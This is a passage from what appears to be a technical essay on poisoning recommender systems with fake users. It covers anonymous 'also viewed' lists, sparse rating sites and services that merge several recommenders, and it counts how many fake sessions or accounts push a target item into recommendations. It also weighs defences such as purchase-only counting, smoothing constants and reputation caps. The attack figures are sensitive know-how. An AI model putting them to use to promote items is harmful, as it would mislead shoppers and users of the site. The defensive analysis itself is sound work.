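The target stays off a list of ten only if ten items stay ahead of it, so the tenth item's share of the votes sets the limit. That share may be small for people with unusual tastes, or on a site where the recommenders rarely agree.

Smaller samples give a stronger guarantee but worse recommendations. In a sample of 20 MovieLens users, the average film has only 1.25 ratings. Sparse data make this conflict much worse. On the Amazon video data, a sample needs about 1,100 of the 5,073 users before the average item has one rating. A single fake user then appears in 22% of the samples, and an item with 60% of the votes is guaranteed to be safe from one fake user but not from two. These figures are for the worst case, in which fake users control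 every sample they appear in, and a real attack would rarely do that. But on sites with sparse data, which are the easiest to attack, an operator can prove that recommendations are safe only against very small attacks.

### A shop with anonymous "also viewed" lists

On such a site, an attacker can most easily inject false data through an anonymous session that pairs the target with an anchor. One session can be enough if the site uses the product form of the co-visitation score with no popularity threshold.

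Van Roy and Yan discuss two ways to control the source of the records. A site could ask for a credit card number to limit false identities, but they object that on a service without payments this would intrude on privacy and drive people away. It could also use only purchases, but it would then ignore the much more plentiful page views. A shop can combine the two ideas, since many of its visitors have already paid for something, by keeping page views but counting each pair of products once per account, and only for accounts that have made a purchase.

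The site can also add a constant to every item's visit count, so that a handful of visits can't produce an extreme score. In the earlier example, a constant of 500 lowers the last listed item's share from 100/1,000 to 100/1,500, or 6.7%, and a new target needs 36 fake co-visits instead of one. However, the constant can also keep genuine new products off the list. One with 20 visits, all shared with the anchor, would score only 20/520, or 3.8%.

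With both controls in place, an attack that took one anonymous session needs 36 paying accounts. Those 36 accounts could still view the target together with many anchors, so the shop also needs to limit how many pairs each account can add. Unlike a popularity threshold, that limit means the attacker needs more paying accounts for each additional group of pages.

### A rating site with few ratings per item

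The easiest attack here is to give top ratings to an item that hardly anyone has rated. In Fang and colleagues' transfer test, 51 fake accounts were enough, with almost any choice of filler items.

A model that treats missing ratings as weak negative evidence, such as WRMF, makes this much harder, but it also ranks little-known items lower. The constant from the previous case has the same drawback. Any rule that gives an item more credit for each additional top rating will rank an item with 51 fake top ratings above one with five genuine ones. Changing the formula can reduce the damage but cannot distinguish fake ratings from genuine ones.

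To prevent this attack, a control has to limit who can influence a score. Van Roy and Yan describe a mechanism by Resnick and Sami (2007) that caps each user's influence on predictions at their reputation, which they earn when their ratings later prove right about an item's quality. Resnick and Sami proved a limit on the distortion that any finite number of manipulators can cause. Under such a rule, 51 new accounts would have little effect until they had given other people useful ratings.

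The rule works least well on items with few ratings, where the site needs it most, because the system checks each rating against later evidence about the same item, and four or five ratings provide little. Genuine new users would also have to wait before their ratings counted, and the average user in the Amazon video data gives fewer than ten. A site could start by accepting ratings only from buyers, which makes each false rating more expensive without making anyone wait for their ratings to count.

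### A service that merges several families

Large services often collect candidates from several recommenders and then rank the combined pool. This can help an attacker, as the small data set shows. With one fake user, the summed co-visitation scores put T above C for user 1, while the user-based and item-based methods, the random walk, matrix factorisation and the two-layer graph network still ranked C higher. With two fake users, all six put T first.

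If the service accepts a candidate from any source, one fake user is therefore enough to get T into the pool ahead of C, so combining families adds an entry point. If the service requires most sources to agree, the attacker needs two fake users. This removes the weakest entry point, but five of the six families already require two on their own, so the combination is no stronger than a typical family.

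On a larger site, agreement between sources helps more when an attack reaches different users through each source. Suppose an attack gets the target into the candidates of 10% of users through one source, 2% through a second and 1% through a third. If these groups overlap only by chance, about 13% of users have the target in their pool, but only 0.3% have it from at least two sources. If each smaller group lies inside the larger ones, the figures are 10% and 2%. Real attacks are probably closer to the second case, because the sources learn from the same records. *IndirectAD* describes its false co-occurrence as working on the data rather than on a particular architecture.

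An attacker can most easily poison a service that combines several sources through the one whose records are easiest to fake, usually anonymous views. To limit this, the service can let views suggest candidates but require support from purchases or established accounts before showing those candidates widely. Two different algorithms trained on the same clicks would not provide that check. With this requirement, the service loses some of the items that only one source can find, and finding such items is a large part of the reason for having several sources.

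Item descriptions are another source that fake users cannot alter. Van Roy and Yan report that some methods using product features are linear, so their limit on distortion also applies to those methods. But sellers usually write the descriptions, so a seller promoting a product may be able to falsify them without creating any fake accounts.
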